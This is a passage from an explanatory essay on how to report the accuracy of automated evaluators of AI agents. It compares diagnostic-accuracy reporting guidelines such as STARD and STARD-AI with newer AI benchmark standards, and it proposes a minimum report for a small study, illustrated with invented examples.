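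*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer version of STARD for AI-based tests, which fills the gap in the table's first row. It requires authors who test on an independent dataset to assess how that dataset differs from the training data. They must also state whether the condition is about as common in their data as it will be for the intended users. For an agent evaluator, that means comparing the agents' success rate in the test data with the rate the intended users will see.

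### Did these rules improve reporting?

They did, but only modestly. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations that found an average gain of 1.4 items after the first version of STARD appeared in 2003. *Radiology*, a leading journal, provides a test of a stricter policy, because it made checklists mandatory in 2016. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023), in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use ...*, compared 39 of its studies from 2015 with 27 from 2019. The median number of items reported rose from 18.0 to 19.5 out of 29, but the changes in individual items varied greatly:

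| Item | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flow diagram | 38% | 96% |
| Whether patients were a consecutive, random or convenience sample | 56% | 93% |
| Handling of indeterminate results | 28% | 22% |
| Handling of missing data | 31% | 22% |
| Table of test results against true condition | 5% | 11% |

With so few studies, the two falls could be chance. But the reporting of indeterminate results, which correspond to an evaluator's undecided runs, shows no sign of improvement. Very few authors published the table of results against true conditions, which lets a reader recalculate the error rates, as the table of counts does for the invented evaluator. The reporting of flow diagrams may have improved so much because an editor can easily see whether a paper has one.

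The comparison has no control journal, and the reviewers who scored the papers knew when each had appeared. *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies* has better evidence on timing. After adjustment for journals' impact factors, adherence was similar in each year before 2003 and then rose by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Adherence didn't improve for SPECT, a form of nuclear imaging. Good reporting was also more closely associated with a journal's impact factor than with a mention of STARD in its instructions to authors.

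All these studies count reported items, so they don't show whether doctors made better decisions as a result.

### What the new AI standards require

STREAM is the most specific of the recent AI standards. It gives full credit for an automated grader if the report either states how well the grader agreed with human experts or another automated grader, or briefly explains why nobody checked. A team applying its evaluator to an unseen domain could therefore skip the check and still get full credit by writing that labels were too expensive.

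STREAM's example answers also show why a report should state the sampling unit for an interval. One answer gives a score of 47.3% with an interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, based on ten runs of the whole benchmark. Another gives a standard deviation of 8.2 points. Dividing 8.2 by √10 and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.1 points, close to the published 5.2. The interval therefore seems to reflect variation between repeat runs on the same questions, and it would probably be too narrow for new questions.

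The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft voluntary practices for benchmark evaluations in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers agents as well as language models and has a section on analysing and reporting results. In a later statistical report, NIST warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can conflate different notions of performance or misstate uncertainty. It recommends statistical models that divide the variation in results among its sources.

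The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in 2026. It advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample, and to check the grader for bias and calibration. For a learned evaluator on a new domain, a representative sample has to include runs from that domain. *Best Practice* doesn't cover interpreting results or evaluating agents, although it says that many of its practices apply to agents too.

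### Objections to fuller reporting

Labels are hard to get in new domains, but a team needs very few to find a serious failure. If it checked ten random verdicts from the invented customer-service domain, there would be a 97% chance that more than half were wrong. Confirming a low error rate takes many more labels, about 460 to estimate a rate near 5% to within two percentage points. A small study can therefore rule out a serious failure, but it can't establish that the original error rate still holds. Reliable labels for deception may not exist at all, in which case the team can only list that domain as untested.

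Few people read long tables. TRIPOD+AI addresses this with a separate 13-item list for abstracts, which includes the number of cases and the performance with its interval, and it allows authors to move some details to a supplement. McCaslin and colleagues count only what appears in the main report, because they worry that readers will miss information published elsewhere. A sensible compromise is to put the average, the worst target and the coverage in the abstract, one row per target in the main text, and the rest in a supplement. The abstract for the invented study could read: "AUROC averaged 0.80 on four new configurations (lowest 0.67) and ranged from 0.22 to 0.77 on three new domains; the evaluator decided 51% of all runs."

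Teams that only want to rank agents can skip much of the table. Suppose two agents have true success rates of 60% and 55%. An evaluator that underrates both by ten points still ranks them correctly, even though its error rate would be unacceptable in a monitor. But if it underrates the better agent by ten points and the other by two, the estimates are 50% and 53%, and the ranking is wrong. The evaluator built by Shi and colleagues underrated all twelve of the top agents they listed, so uneven errors are a realistic concern. These teams can leave out AUROC, but they should report estimated and true success rates for each held-out agent.

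Box-ticking is a harder objection to answer. In one team's completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, most entries give only the section where the information appears, and the rows for sample size and error analysis are blank. McCaslin and colleagues tried to discourage superficial answers by replacing vague questions with concrete ones, but they acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if the evaluation is badly flawed.

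Publishing the data is a better safeguard than adding items. For the invented study, this would be a file with one row for each of the 1,540 runs collected, showing its target, task, score and true outcome, and whether the team excluded it. Anyone could then undo the reversal or restore the undecided runs. Readers still couldn't see from the file which targets the team had tested and left out, so the team should also publish its list of targets before the test.

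### A minimum report for a small study

A team with one new configuration and a few dozen labelled runs can't fill in the full table, but it can report seven things:

1. What is new in the target, and what it shares with the training data.
2. How many runs the team collected, included and decided.
3. The signed AUROC over all included runs, with the direction fixed on source data.
4. The number of wrong verdicts at the source thresholds, out of the number of verdicts.
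5. An interval, with its sampling unit and the number of clusters.
6. The result of one simple baseline on the same runs.
7. Any choice the team made after seeing results from the target.

All seven fit in a short paragraph. Here is one for another invented study:

"We tested the evaluator on one new configuration, a new model in a familiar scaffold. We collected 42 runs, one per task, and excluded two that crashed. The evaluator gave verdicts on 22 of the other 40 runs at the original thresholds, and four of those verdicts were wrong (18%; 95% interval for new tasks 5% to 40%). AUROC over all 40 runs was 0.78, compared with 0.64 for run length. We chose no settings after seeing these results. Because we tested only one configuration, we can't estimate how much accuracy varies between configurations."
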